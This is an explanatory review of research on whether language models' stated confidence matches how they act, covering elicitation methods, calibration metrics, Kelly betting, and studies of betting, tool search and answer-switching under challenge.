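# The gap between the confidence language models state and how they act

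## What is stated confidence, and what would acting on it look like?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution over possible continuations. If someone asks the model a question and then asks how likely its answer is to be right, the probability it gives is its stated confidence. A user may consider that number when deciding whether to check the answer. In agentic systems, where a model also searches, places orders or edits files, designers increasingly let the model proceed alone when its stated confidence is high and send the task to a person when it is low, as Joshi noted in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026).

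This arrangement works only if the number matches how often the model is right and the model acts accordingly. Researchers have measured how well stated confidence matches accuracy for years, but they have given much less attention to whether it matches conduct. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested this directly and found that models bet, searched and gave way to objections in ways that their own confidence did not support. They called the mismatch the action-belief gap. Here "belief" means a probability that an experimenter obtains from the model, and there are several ways to obtain one.

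### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way is to ask. A prompt for verbal confidence might read:

> Who was the third president of the United States? Give your best answer, then a number from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to be correct.

A reply of "Thomas Jefferson, 90" counts as a verbal confidence of 0.90. Asking for confidence this way works on any model that produces text, and it yields the number a user would see. But the numbers can bunch at the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Rewording the request shifts the numbers, but *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that prompting alone does not consistently remove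 overconfidence.

Logit confidence bypasses the written number. (A logit is the raw score from which a model computes the probability of a token.) The experimenter shows the model its own answer and asks for a one-letter verdict:

> Question: Who was the third president of the United States? Proposed answer: Thomas Jefferson. Is the proposed answer (A) True or (B) False? Reply with one letter.

The relevant measure is the probability that the model assigned to each letter before it wrote one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called the probability of "true" P(True). Pal and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the two options so that they sum to one. For example, if the model puts 0.72 on "true" and 0.08 on "false", the rescaled probability of "true" is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. The probability of the words "Thomas Jefferson" is harder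 to interpret, because the model also assigns probability to "Jefferson", "President Jefferson" and every other way of naming the man. As Lin, Hilton and Evans observed in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), the probability of a string measures uncertainty about phrasing as well as about the claim.

Sampling confidence requires no question about confidence at all. The experimenter turns on the random element in the model's choice of tokens, puts one plain question many times, and counts how many answers agree:

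> Who was the third president of the United States? Reply with the name only.

Suppose five runs return Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. Jefferson appears in two of the five, so the sampling confidence in Jefferson is 0.40. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use ten runs and take the share whose answers match the first. Pal and colleagues use 100 runs and have a second model judge which answers mean the same thing. All those runs cost money, and they measure stability, so a model that gives the same wrong name every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

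### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its frequency of being right: of the answers to which it assigns 0.70, about 70% are correct. In symbols, Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the distance between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and averages those distances with each bin weighted by its size:

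ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a confidence of 0.90, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.60, and 30 of those (75%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.15, so ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12. Comparing only the averages would miss this error, since average confidence is 0.78 and overall accuracy is 78%. The overconfidence in one bin cancels out the underconfidence in the other.

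In the same example, answers at 0.90 are barely more reliable than answers at 0.60, so stated confidence is a poor guide to which answers to check. This second fault is a failure of discrimination, the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5, perfect ranking scores 1, and the 100 answers above score about 0.53.

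A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that assigns 0.70 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. Discrimination is more useful than calibration for some decisions, such as choosing among several attempts at one problem. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how systems use uncertainty, describes methods that make this choice. A score that separates the good attempt from the bad ones helps even if its absolute level is too high,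 and methods with good overall calibration often separate them poorly.

A model's ECE depends heavily on how its confidence is measured. On FreshQA, a set of 600 factual questions, Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 32.1% correctly. Its ECE was highest for verbal confidence, at 0.51, compared with 0.40 for P(True) and 0.14 for sampling. Pal and colleagues, averaging over other models and tasks, found that ECE was highest for logit confidence, at 0.43, compared with 0.13 for verbal confidence and 0.12 for sampling. ECE also depends on accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models. If two models claim certainty about every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.40 even though they assign confidence in the same way. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models with accuracy held equal,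 the model that had seemed better calibrated seemed worse in 265 of 720 comparisons. Of those reversals, 122 held in at least 95% of the resampled datasets.

Nearly all of these methods were developed on isolated questions. In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence beside its answers to arithmetic problems, using its own success rate on each type of problem as the target. After training on addition and subtraction, the model's stated confidences had a mean squared error of 0.22 on a different set of problems that had several right answers, compared with 0.37 for the probability of the answer's tokens. Two months later Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models of up to 52 billion parameters were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. P(True) on the models' own answers was poorly calibrated unless the prompt also contained worked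 examples. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chat models tuned on human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. On three question-answering benchmarks, verbal confidence was typically better calibrated than token probabilities, often with half the ECE.

Benchmarks of this kind suited calibration tests because each item stands alone and has an answer key, and measuring calibration requires only a confidence and whether the answer was right. They are still the usual test when anyone measures calibration at all. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

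### What changes when the model acts

Static elicitation measures a model's confidence on an isolated question. The model's context, meaning all the text available to it, then contains little besides the question. When the model is working on a task, its context may also contain descriptions of tools it can call, a market price, a user's objection, and a record of its own earlier steps, some of them mistaken. Because every output depends on the whole context, the isolated confidence and the later action come from different inputs, even when both concern the same question.

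Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's measured confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer fixed and varied only the text before it, across five open models and four question-answering datasets. Confidence, measured as the probability of the answer's tokens, averaged 0.149 after a bare question. It averaged 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. AUROC also rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change in prompt altered how the answers ranked by confidence as well as the average. Token probability is more fragile than P(True) or a written percentage, and the main experiments used models with under ten billion parameters, though the shift also appeared in four larger ones. The prompts were only a few lines long, whereas an agent halfway through a job may have thousands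 of lines of history.

Joshi provides some direct evidence on how performance changes from isolated to live settings, using a chess variant in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins. On every turn, the model gives a move and probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece is. Models did better on single positions presented outside a game than in real play, by 28.4 points in one configuration and 41.2 in another. The size of the drop may not carry over to office work, because the test used a particular game and particular models. But its direction is a reason to distrust confidence figures collected on isolated items and then applied to an agent.

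Acting on confidence also changes when an estimate is needed and what it is about. A conventional confidence score comes after the answer and describes it. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent has to choose between answering from memory, calling a tool and asking a person, and that one score on a finished text does not support those choices. The agent may also need a different probability, such as whether a ten-step plan will succeed, when the benchmark only measured whether one sentence is true.

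This complicates the study of the action-belief gap. If a model had a confidence of 0.50 before a search and would give 0.90 after it, declining to search again is reasonable, but an experimenter who uses the earlier figure will wrongly record an inconsistency. Pal and colleagues therefore distinguish two problems with applying static confidence to agents. First, the setting may change the model's confidence. Second, applying it assumes that the model acts in line with its confidence, whatever that is, and they set out to test this assumption.

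### Two rules that link confidence to action

To say that an action departs from a confidence, one needs a rule for what the confidence would make reasonable. Decision theory supplies one as soon as someone fixes the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns +1, a wrong one costs L, and abstaining (declining to answer when an answer was possible) earns 0. With confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − (1 − c)L. That is at least zero exactly when

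c ≥ L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, L is 1 and the model should answer when its confidence is 0.50 or above. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 0.80, and at nineteen times it is 0.95. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Most benchmarks have no penalty, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, because they score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero. A model that never abstains on such a benchmark is acting correctly under its scoring rules.

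The rule can also be used to measure how much a departure from it lowers the expected score. At L = 4, answering with a confidence of 0.60 has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40 × 4 = −1.00, while abstaining scores zero. The difference of 1.00 is the regret, which is the expected value lost compared with the best action under the same belief. Answering at 0.79 is also on the wrong side of the threshold, but its regret is only 0.05, a difference that a count of wrong-side decisions would miss.

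The same scheme can cover other options, such as a search tool that always returns the right answer but reduces the payoff by k. Searching earns 1 − k, so answering unaided is better only when c is at least 1 − k/(1 + L). With L = 1 and k = 0.10, the model should search whenever its confidence is below 0.95. Without stated values for L and k, no particular threshold follows. Pal and colleagues' prompt gave no such values and told models to search only if unsure, so they required only that models search more often as their confidence falls.

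The second rule covers bets, where the question is how much as well as whether. In a prediction market a share of "Yes" costs m and pays 1 if the event happens, so m acts as the market's probability. Take a bettor whose own probability p is above m. If the bettor cares only about expected money, the best bet is everything on Yes, however small the difference between p and m. Economists usually assume instead that each further dollar matters less to someone who already has many, and a common way to model this is to let utility be the logarithm of wealth. Staking a fraction f of capital then multiplies wealth by 1 + f(1 − m)/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it does not. The bettor picks f to maximise

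p × log(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (p − m) / (1 − m),

which gamblers and investors know as the Kelly criterion. A belief of 0.35 at a price of 0.25 stakes 0.10/0.75 of capital, or $13.3 out of $100. This is the worked example that Pal and colleagues put in their coin-toss prompt. When p is below m, the bettor buys "No", and the fraction becomes (m − p)/m. Here the prompt contains a slip. It advises $13.3 on No for a belief of 0.15 at the same price, where the formula gives $40. The mistake could distort the size of a model's bets on No, though it leaves the choice of side intact.

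If a model bets to maximize expected logarithmic utility, an experimenter can infer the probability it is acting on from the size of its bet. When the model stakes a fraction f of its capital on Yes at price m, the implied probability is p = m + f(1 − m). A model that stakes half its capital at a price of 0.25 is therefore betting as though the probability were 0.625. If it had stated 0.30, its stated and implied probabilities would differ by 0.325. From a decision to answer or abstain, the experimenter can infer only whether the implied probability is above or below the threshold.

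### Two agents with the same calibration

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 tasks. It states a confidence of 0.95 on 500 of them and gets 475 right. On the other 500 it states 0.60 and gets 300 right. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so the ECE is zero. The AUROC is a respectable 0.75 or so. Without help, the agent would make 225 errors, 25 in the confident group and 200 in the other.

The agent can now escalate tasks to a person, who we assume gets them right. One version escalates every task on which its confidence is below 0.80, which is half of them. A second version states the same confidences and would give the same answers, but escalates a random tenth of its tasks. Some of the first version's advantage comes just from escalating more tasks, so the table also includes a version that escalates a random half. The scores use L = 4 and count an escalated task as zero, which makes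 0.80 the right threshold.

| Escalation policy | Tasks escalated | Expected errors left | Expected score | Decisions that fit stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything below 0.80 | 500 | 25 | +375 | 100% |
| A random tenth | 100 | about 202 | about −112 | 50% |
| A random half | 500 | about 112 | about −62 | 50% |

With the same number of tasks escalated, following the stated confidence leaves 25 errors and ignoring it leaves about 112. The last column is policy consistency, the share of decisions that match the best decision given the model's stated confidence. Static measures of calibration, such as ECE, AUROC and the Brier score, cannot distinguish these agents because they use only the confidence and verdict for each task, which are identical for all three agents.

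A phrase like "the model knows when it is unsure" combines two properties that the example separates: calibration, which is how well the statement fits the facts, and policy consistency, which is how well the action fits the statement. The two random agents are perfectly calibrated but fail on policy consistency. A model can also act consistently on poorly calibrated beliefs. In Joshi's chess games, one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, made 62 captures while putting a probability of at least 0.5 on the captured piece being the hidden royal one, and it was right once. Capturing a piece that probably wins the game is sensible, so the moves fitted the stated beliefs, but the beliefs were badly wrong. Joshi cautions that captures are a skewed sample, since a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the royal one. Even so, a perfect consistency score would not have made those probabilities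 reliable.

A model's stated confidence may also leave out information that its actions draw on. Suppose an agent escalates 200 of the 500 tasks with a stated confidence of 0.60 and completes the other 300 itself. Under the threshold rule, it should have escalated those 300 too. But suppose it gets 260 of the 300 right and would have gotten only 40 of the escalated 200 right. The total is still 300 right out of 500, so the stated 0.60 remains perfectly calibrated. Yet the agent was right on 87% of the tasks it kept, which is above the threshold, and at L = 4 keeping them earned 260 − 160 = 100 points that strictly following the rule would have given up. The model distinguished between the two groups of tasks when it acted, but its stated confidence was the same for both.

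Low policy consistency can therefore mean that the model does not act on its own confidence, or that the experimenter's measurement poorly reflects the confidence the model is using. Pal and colleagues find both explanations plausible. They add that a model may have no fixed internal confidence to measure.

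## Do models bet, search and defend answers in line with their stated confidence?

Pal and colleagues ran the fullest test of the action-belief gap so far, posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four closed ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They measured each model's confidence on isolated questions, then asked the same questions in settings where the model had to bet on the answer, could search for it, or met an objection to it. Every model departed from its measured confidence in at least one setting, but how far depended heavily on the test and on how they measured confidence.

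### Betting against a market price

A model might bet badly because it cannot work out a bet at all, so Pal and colleagues began with a coin toss. In the prompt, they described a market on a fair coin in which Yes (heads) cost 0.25 or 0.75, gave the model $100, and told it to maximise either expected money or expected logarithmic utility. The best bet on the underpriced side is the whole $100 for expected money and a third of it for logarithmic utility, since (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.333. They scored each bet by its distance in dollars from the best one, so $100 on the wrong side is 200 away from $100 on the right side.

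GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best bet every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral made the best bet for expected money and came within $21 of it for logarithmic utility. Llama always chose the right side but missed the best amount by $33 to $50. Only Gemma chose the wrong side, which it did in two of its four bets, once betting the full $100.

The faulty Kelly example mentioned earlier, which gave $13.3 on No instead of $40, appeared in the logarithmic version of this warm-up. At a price of 0.75, a model that copied its mistake of dividing by 1 − m instead of m would stake $100 on No instead of $33.3, about $67 too much. No model that chose the right side in the logarithmic version missed by more than $33, so the error seems to have had little effect. The main test's prompt has one worked example, which correctly gives $18.3 on Yes for a belief of 0.554 at a price of 0.454.

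The main test used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. All opened after 1 January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the seven models, and at least 100 people had forecast each one. Pal and colleagues obtained each model's verbal and logit confidence that the event would happen. Separately, they showed the model the market's probability and asked it to bet with $100 in capital.

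One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. The market gave this a probability of 0.454. A model that had stated a probability of 0.30 should bet on No, and under logarithmic utility it should stake (0.454 − 0.30)/0.454 of its $100 capital, or $33.9. A $20 bet on Yes would be on the wrong side and differ from the best bet by $53.9.

In every condition, each model bet on the side favoured by its own elicited probability at most 79% of the time. The GPT models bet on the opposite side more often than not. Under logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than either staking nothing or betting as though every event had a probability of 0.50. But the sides a model chose under the two utilities had a correlation of about 0.9, so it was following some fairly stable rule.

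One defence of the models is that a market price is evidence. The forecasters on Metaculus may know more than the model does, and a sensible bettor who sees their price should move towards it. This can explain bets that are too small, but it cannot explain bets on the wrong side. If the model moves a fraction w of the way from its own probability p to the price m, its new probability is q = p + w(m − p), and so

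q − m = (1 − w)(p − m).

As long as w is below 1, q is on the same side of the price as p was, and the Kelly bet is multiplied by 1 − w. In the revenue example, a model that moved halfway from 0.30 to 0.454 would arrive at 0.377 and stake $17 on No. At 0.454 it would stake nothing, and it would have a reason to buy Yes only if its estimate rose above 0.454.

Near-ties are a better explanation for the mismatches, but they don't explain why the GPT models' match rates were below 50%. If a model gives a probability of 0.46 the first time it is asked and 0.45 the second, it favours Yes at a price of 0.454 the first time and No the second. A count of wrong-side bets gives this switch the same weight as a disagreement of 30 points. Measuring the distance from the bet that maximises expected money exaggerates it further, because that bet jumps from $100 on No to $100 on Yes as the belief crosses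 the price. But random noise of this kind only pulls the match rate towards 50%, not below it.

A model would fall below 50% if it followed a rule that conflicts with the Kelly rule on most questions. For example, it might bet on whichever outcome it thinks is more likely, regardless of price. If it gave Yes a probability of 0.60 and Yes was priced at 0.75, it would buy Yes, while a model following the Kelly rule would buy No. The coin toss would not have revealed this, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely. Pal and colleagues did not test this explanation, although they had the beliefs, prices and bets to do so.

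Some of the apparent contradictions may also arise because the model's estimate changed between measurements, as in the earlier example where confidence rose after a search. In the betting task, the model was told to form its own probability before comparing it with the price and could reason in writing, whereas the logit measure came from a single letter with no reasoning.

The distances from the best bet deserve less weight than the choice of side. The prompt required a bet, so the models couldn't really stake nothing. Careful traders also often stake less than the full Kelly amount. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of it, because the probability used in the formula is an estimate. A model that staked a quarter of the Kelly amount would be on the right side every time but still some distance from the best bet.

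Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked for the probabilities and the bet in one reply, so that estimates could not shift between the two, in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and staked up to $100 of virtual money. The correlation between stake and confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and −0.20 for Claude.

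These correlations do not show which model's bets best match its stated probabilities. A bettor should stake more when its probability exceeds the price by more, whether or not the outcome is likely. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that margin, so Grok was mostly staking more on favourites. Claude staked more on unlikely outcomes that it considered underpriced, which may be consistent with its stated probabilities. Claude lost 18.1% of the money it staked, but inaccurate probabilities can cause a loss even when the bets follow them.

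Stakes can carry information about accuracy even when nobody asks for a probability. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, ran a small pilot in which models bet an invented currency on whether other models would answer maths and logic questions correctly. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max each made predictions about six models over four rounds of 25 questions. They began with 1,000,000 coins, could stake up to 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, and learned the results after every round. Betting raised accuracy only slightly over a condition without stakes, from 79.1% to 81.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. But larger stakes went with more accurate predictions:

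| Stake in coins | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 and above | 170 | 98.8% |

Timing explains some of this pattern. Each round had 150 predictions, and the total staked could not exceed the coins in hand, so the average stake in the first round was at most 6,667. By the fourth round the models held 4.3 million coins on average, enough for an average stake of nearly 29,000. Accuracy meanwhile rose from 75.3% to 87.2% as feedback accumulated, so the models could place larger stakes as they got better at the task. Timing cannot explain all of it, since the predictions with the largest stakes were right more often than the average prediction in the last round.

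Todasco's pilot is evidence that the size of a bet can distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. It does not measure the action-belief gap, because Todasco never asked for a probability to compare with the stake. The stake also can't be read directly as a probability, because the smallest bets were right 74% of the time, when being right 50% of the time was enough to break even.

### Calling a search tool

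For the search test, Pal and colleagues drew 400 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and recorded each model's answer along with its verbal and logit confidence. In a separate conversation, they asked each question again and offered a search tool. They told the model that the tool would give reliably correct answers and to use it only if unsure.

Without a stated threshold, consistency requires only that a model search less often as its confidence rises. Pal and colleagues scored this as follows:

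1. Sort the questions by the model's confidence and cut them into ten bins of equal size, here 40 questions each.
2. In each bin, find the share of questions that the model answered without searching.
3. Rank the bins by confidence, then rank them again by that share.
4. Compare the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation.

With n bins, and d as the difference between a bin's two ranks, the correlation is

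ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which for ten bins is 1 − Σd²/165. If the share rises from every bin to the next, ρ is +1. If one pair of neighbouring bins is out of order, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.988. If the order is completely reversed, ρ is −1.

This score is imprecise because it uses only ten bins. If confidence and searching were unrelated, ρ would still land above 0.65 or below −0.65 by chance about one time in twenty, so a single score between those values is weak evidence either way. The procedure also works poorly for verbal confidence. If a model writes 0.95 beside most of its answers, several bin boundaries fall at 0.95, and the order of the questions with that value doesn't reflect any difference in stated confidence.

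Most models had positive scores well below +1. Mistral scored about zero with verbal confidence, as did Llama with logit confidence. Pal and colleagues also report that models frequently answered without searching when their measured confidence was near zero. This is stronger evidence of a gap than the correlations, because a model with almost no confidence is unsure by any definition. But it depends on the confidence measurements being accurate, which is doubtful for logit confidence, given its high ECE.

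Experimenters can also judge a model's searches without measuring its confidence, by checking whether it can answer correctly without tools. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) put each question to a model ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. They then offered a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. By this standard, four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters either called an unnecessary tool or skipped a necessary one on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions.

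Qwen3-8B's more common error depended on the type of question. It made needless tool calls on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems and missed necessary ones on 3.5%. On the factual questions, it made needless calls on 13.2% and missed necessary ones on 17.9%. A general tendency to overuse or underuse tools would not produce both results.

Cheng and colleagues count a model as "needing" the tool even if it is right nine times out of ten. This strict standard makes sense only if calling the tool has very little downside. Their mismatch rates also combine two faults. A model may call a tool at the wrong time because it misjudges its own ability or because it does not act on a sound judgement.

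### Standing by an answer under challenge

In the challenge test, Pal and colleagues had a model answer a question, sent it a message such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect", and recorded whether it kept its answer. They used four datasets: 479 problems about what a piece of code outputs (Code Execution), 1,000 short factual questions (SimpleQA), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,000 school maths problems (GSM-Symbolic). They sent the message whether or not the answer was right, so the model had no reason to believe some challenges more than others and should have kept its answer more often when it was more confident. The score is again a rank correlation over ten bins, here between confidence and how often the model kept its answer.

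They measured logit confidence for all seven models but, because of the cost, sampling confidence only for the three open ones.

| Model and measure | Code Execution | SimpleQA | GPQA | GSM-Symbolic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, logit | −0.164 | −0.891 | 0.224 | 0.988 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sampling | 0.903 | 0.636 | 0.018 | 0.782 | 0.585 |
| Gemma 2 9B, logit | 0.891 | 0.224 | 1.000 | 0.927 | 0.761 |
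| Gemma 2 9B, sampling | 0.988 | 0.297 | 0.116 | 0.891 | 0.573 |
| Mistral Small, logit | 0.345 | 0.806 | −0.467 | 1.000 | 0.421 |
| Mistral Small, sampling | 0.809 | 0.243 | 0.758 | 0.927 | 0.684 |
| GPT-4o, logit | 0.863 | 0.758 | 0.903 | 0.821 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4o mini, logit | 0.903 | 0.964 | 0.758 | 0.891 | 0.879 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, logit | 0.589 | 0.748 | −0.168 | 0.573 | 0.436 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, logit | 0.397 | 0.742 | 0.407 | 0.705 | 0.563 |

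The two GPT models had the highest averages here, although they had done badly at betting, so a model's consistency in one setting is a poor guide to its consistency in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than the small open models.

On SimpleQA, Llama scored −0.891 by logit confidence and +0.636 by sampling, even though it gave the same answers and stuck to the same ones in both cases. Only the order of the questions by confidence changed. The logit score alone suggests that Llama tends to defend the answers it is least confident in, while the sampling score suggests that it behaves fairly sensibly. Sampling doesn't always give the higher score, since Gemma scored 1.000 on GPQA by logit confidence and 0.116 by sampling. In cases like these, the score depends as much on how confidence is measured as on the model.

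A high score can also come from a weak effect. Each SimpleQA bin holds 100 questions, so a model that stuck to one more answer in each successive bin, going from 50% in the lowest to 59% in the highest, would score +1, the same as a model that went from 5% to 95%. When users objected, the first model would give up 41% of its most confident answers and the second would give up 5%.

The scores also don't settle whether a model gives way too easily, because that depends on how reliable the objector is, which the challenge message didn't specify. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) specified it in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then showed them advice from a fictional second model along with its stated accuracy, which they varied from 50% to 100%. Most of the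 results come from Gemma 3 12B, whose confidence they took from the probabilities of the two answer letters, rescaled to fit its accuracy (ECE 0.09, AUROC 0.88).

With a stated accuracy, probability theory gives the point at which the model should switch. Suppose it has confidence c in its answer, and an adviser who is right with probability a picks the other option. The odds that the model's original answer is right are now

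c(1 − a) / ((1 − c)a),

and these are at least even exactly when c ≥ a. The model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence. Advice at 50% is a coin flip and should change nothing.

Gemma's confidence did predict its conduct. Across all the conditions, it changed its mind less often when its initial confidence was higher. But it gave way far too readily. When its first answer was hidden and the advice opposed it, Gemma switched more often than not at any confidence below the following levels:

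| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Switching justified below | Gemma switched more often than not below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

At a confidence of 0.90, Gemma usually abandoned its answer for that of an adviser with a stated accuracy of 60%. An ideal reasoner would keep its answer and still give it a probability of 0.86. Gemma switched less often as its confidence rose, so a rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer would be high, even though Gemma switched far too often.

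How often Gemma switched answers also depended on whether the prompt showed its first answer. When given opposing advice, it switched in 85.0% of cases if the experimenters had replaced that answer with "xx", and in 39.2% if the answer was visible. Showing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although this added no information. The effect on switching disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model. GPT-4o and o1-preview also switched less often when their first answers were visible.

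Pal and colleagues' conflicting scores may partly reflect how they measured confidence. In their challenge test, the logit measure is taken by showing the model its own answer and asking whether it is true, while sampling involves asking the question afresh each time. If seeing the answer inflates confidence more on some questions than on others, the two measures will rank the questions differently.

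Kumaran and colleagues found a more orderly link between confidence and behavior than Pal and colleagues did, but their conditions made one easier to find. Every question had two options, the confidence measure was tuned to the task, and the analysis of switching points used 10,000 questions per condition. They attribute the excessive switching to training on human feedback, which may make models too deferential. But they add that simple deference would also make models overweight supporting advice, and Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice but only 1.1 times as far after supporting advice.

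### Calibration, ability and consistency

Pal and colleagues also asked whether better calibrated or more capable models act more consistently. Averaged across tests and measures of confidence, the rank correlation between consistency and calibration was 0.17, and between consistency and task performance it was 0.51. In the betting test, two of the four correlations with calibration were negative, meaning that better calibrated models tended to bet further from their own beliefs. They conclude that acting on confidence is largely separate from being calibrated.

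Seven models are too few to establish this. A single rank correlation of 0.17 among seven models has a 95% interval of very roughly −0.7 to +0.8. Significance at the 5% level would require a correlation of about 0.79, and only one of the twelve for betting and search reaches that (between accuracy and search consistency, with logit confidence). Averaging over the tests helps less than it would if each test used different models. For betting, Pal and colleagues also had to measure calibration on a separate set of 127 resolved questions, because the 366 questions used for the bets had no outcomes yet. The escalation example showed that calibration does not guarantee consistency, but these data cannot rule out that the two go together in practice.

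The same caution applies to their comparison of the three measures of confidence:

| Measure | Average ECE | Average consistency | Tests that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.428 | 0.472 | All three |
| Verbal | 0.127 | 0.361 | Betting and search |
| Sampling | 0.117 | 0.614 | Challenge, open models only |

Verbal and sampling confidence are about equally well calibrated but differ widely in consistency. Pal and colleagues take this as more evidence that calibration does not predict consistency, but no test used both measures. The 0.614 for sampling is the average of the three open models' scores in the challenge test. Logit confidence averages 0.407 for the same models in that test, so sampling scores higher on average, though not for Gemma. Verbal confidence may have scored low only because one of its two tests was betting, where every model did poorly.

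### Evidence from newer models

OpenAI and Google have since superseded the closed models that Pal and colleagues tested, and no one appears to have published a replication on models released in 2026. The closest later test is *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which examined nine models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5. It used 500 cases from each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

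The study collected 16 separate replies for every case, including a written probability and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Four of the decisions were bets that won r points if the event occurred and lost one point otherwise, with r set to 2, 4, 9 or 19. Accepting a bet gains points on average when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), so the thresholds were 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. Other prompts posed the same choices by stating the probability threshold directly, or by giving relative penalties for missed cases and false alarms.

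The most capable models' written probabilities predicted their decisions well. Smolin and Wilder first predicted each reply from all the model's other replies to the same case. Using the written probability alone, they recovered more than 90% of that predictive success. In weak models, the written probability was much less useful. GPT-5.6 Terra also switched from refusing to accepting close to the instructed threshold, however the prompt framed the choice. Weaker models switched further from the threshold, and they often required a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet.

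These results suggest that the gap narrows as models improve, but the test was also easier than betting on Metaculus. There was no market price to disagree with, and the model did not have to choose a side or a stake. All the thresholds were at or below one third, so no bet required high confidence. Smolin and Wilder also tested none of Pal and colleagues' seven models, so the better results could come from the newer models or from the simpler task. Another 2026 paper, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, still finds a gap. It reports that models in strategic games fail to turn accurate estimates into good moves, even when they have stated those estimates.

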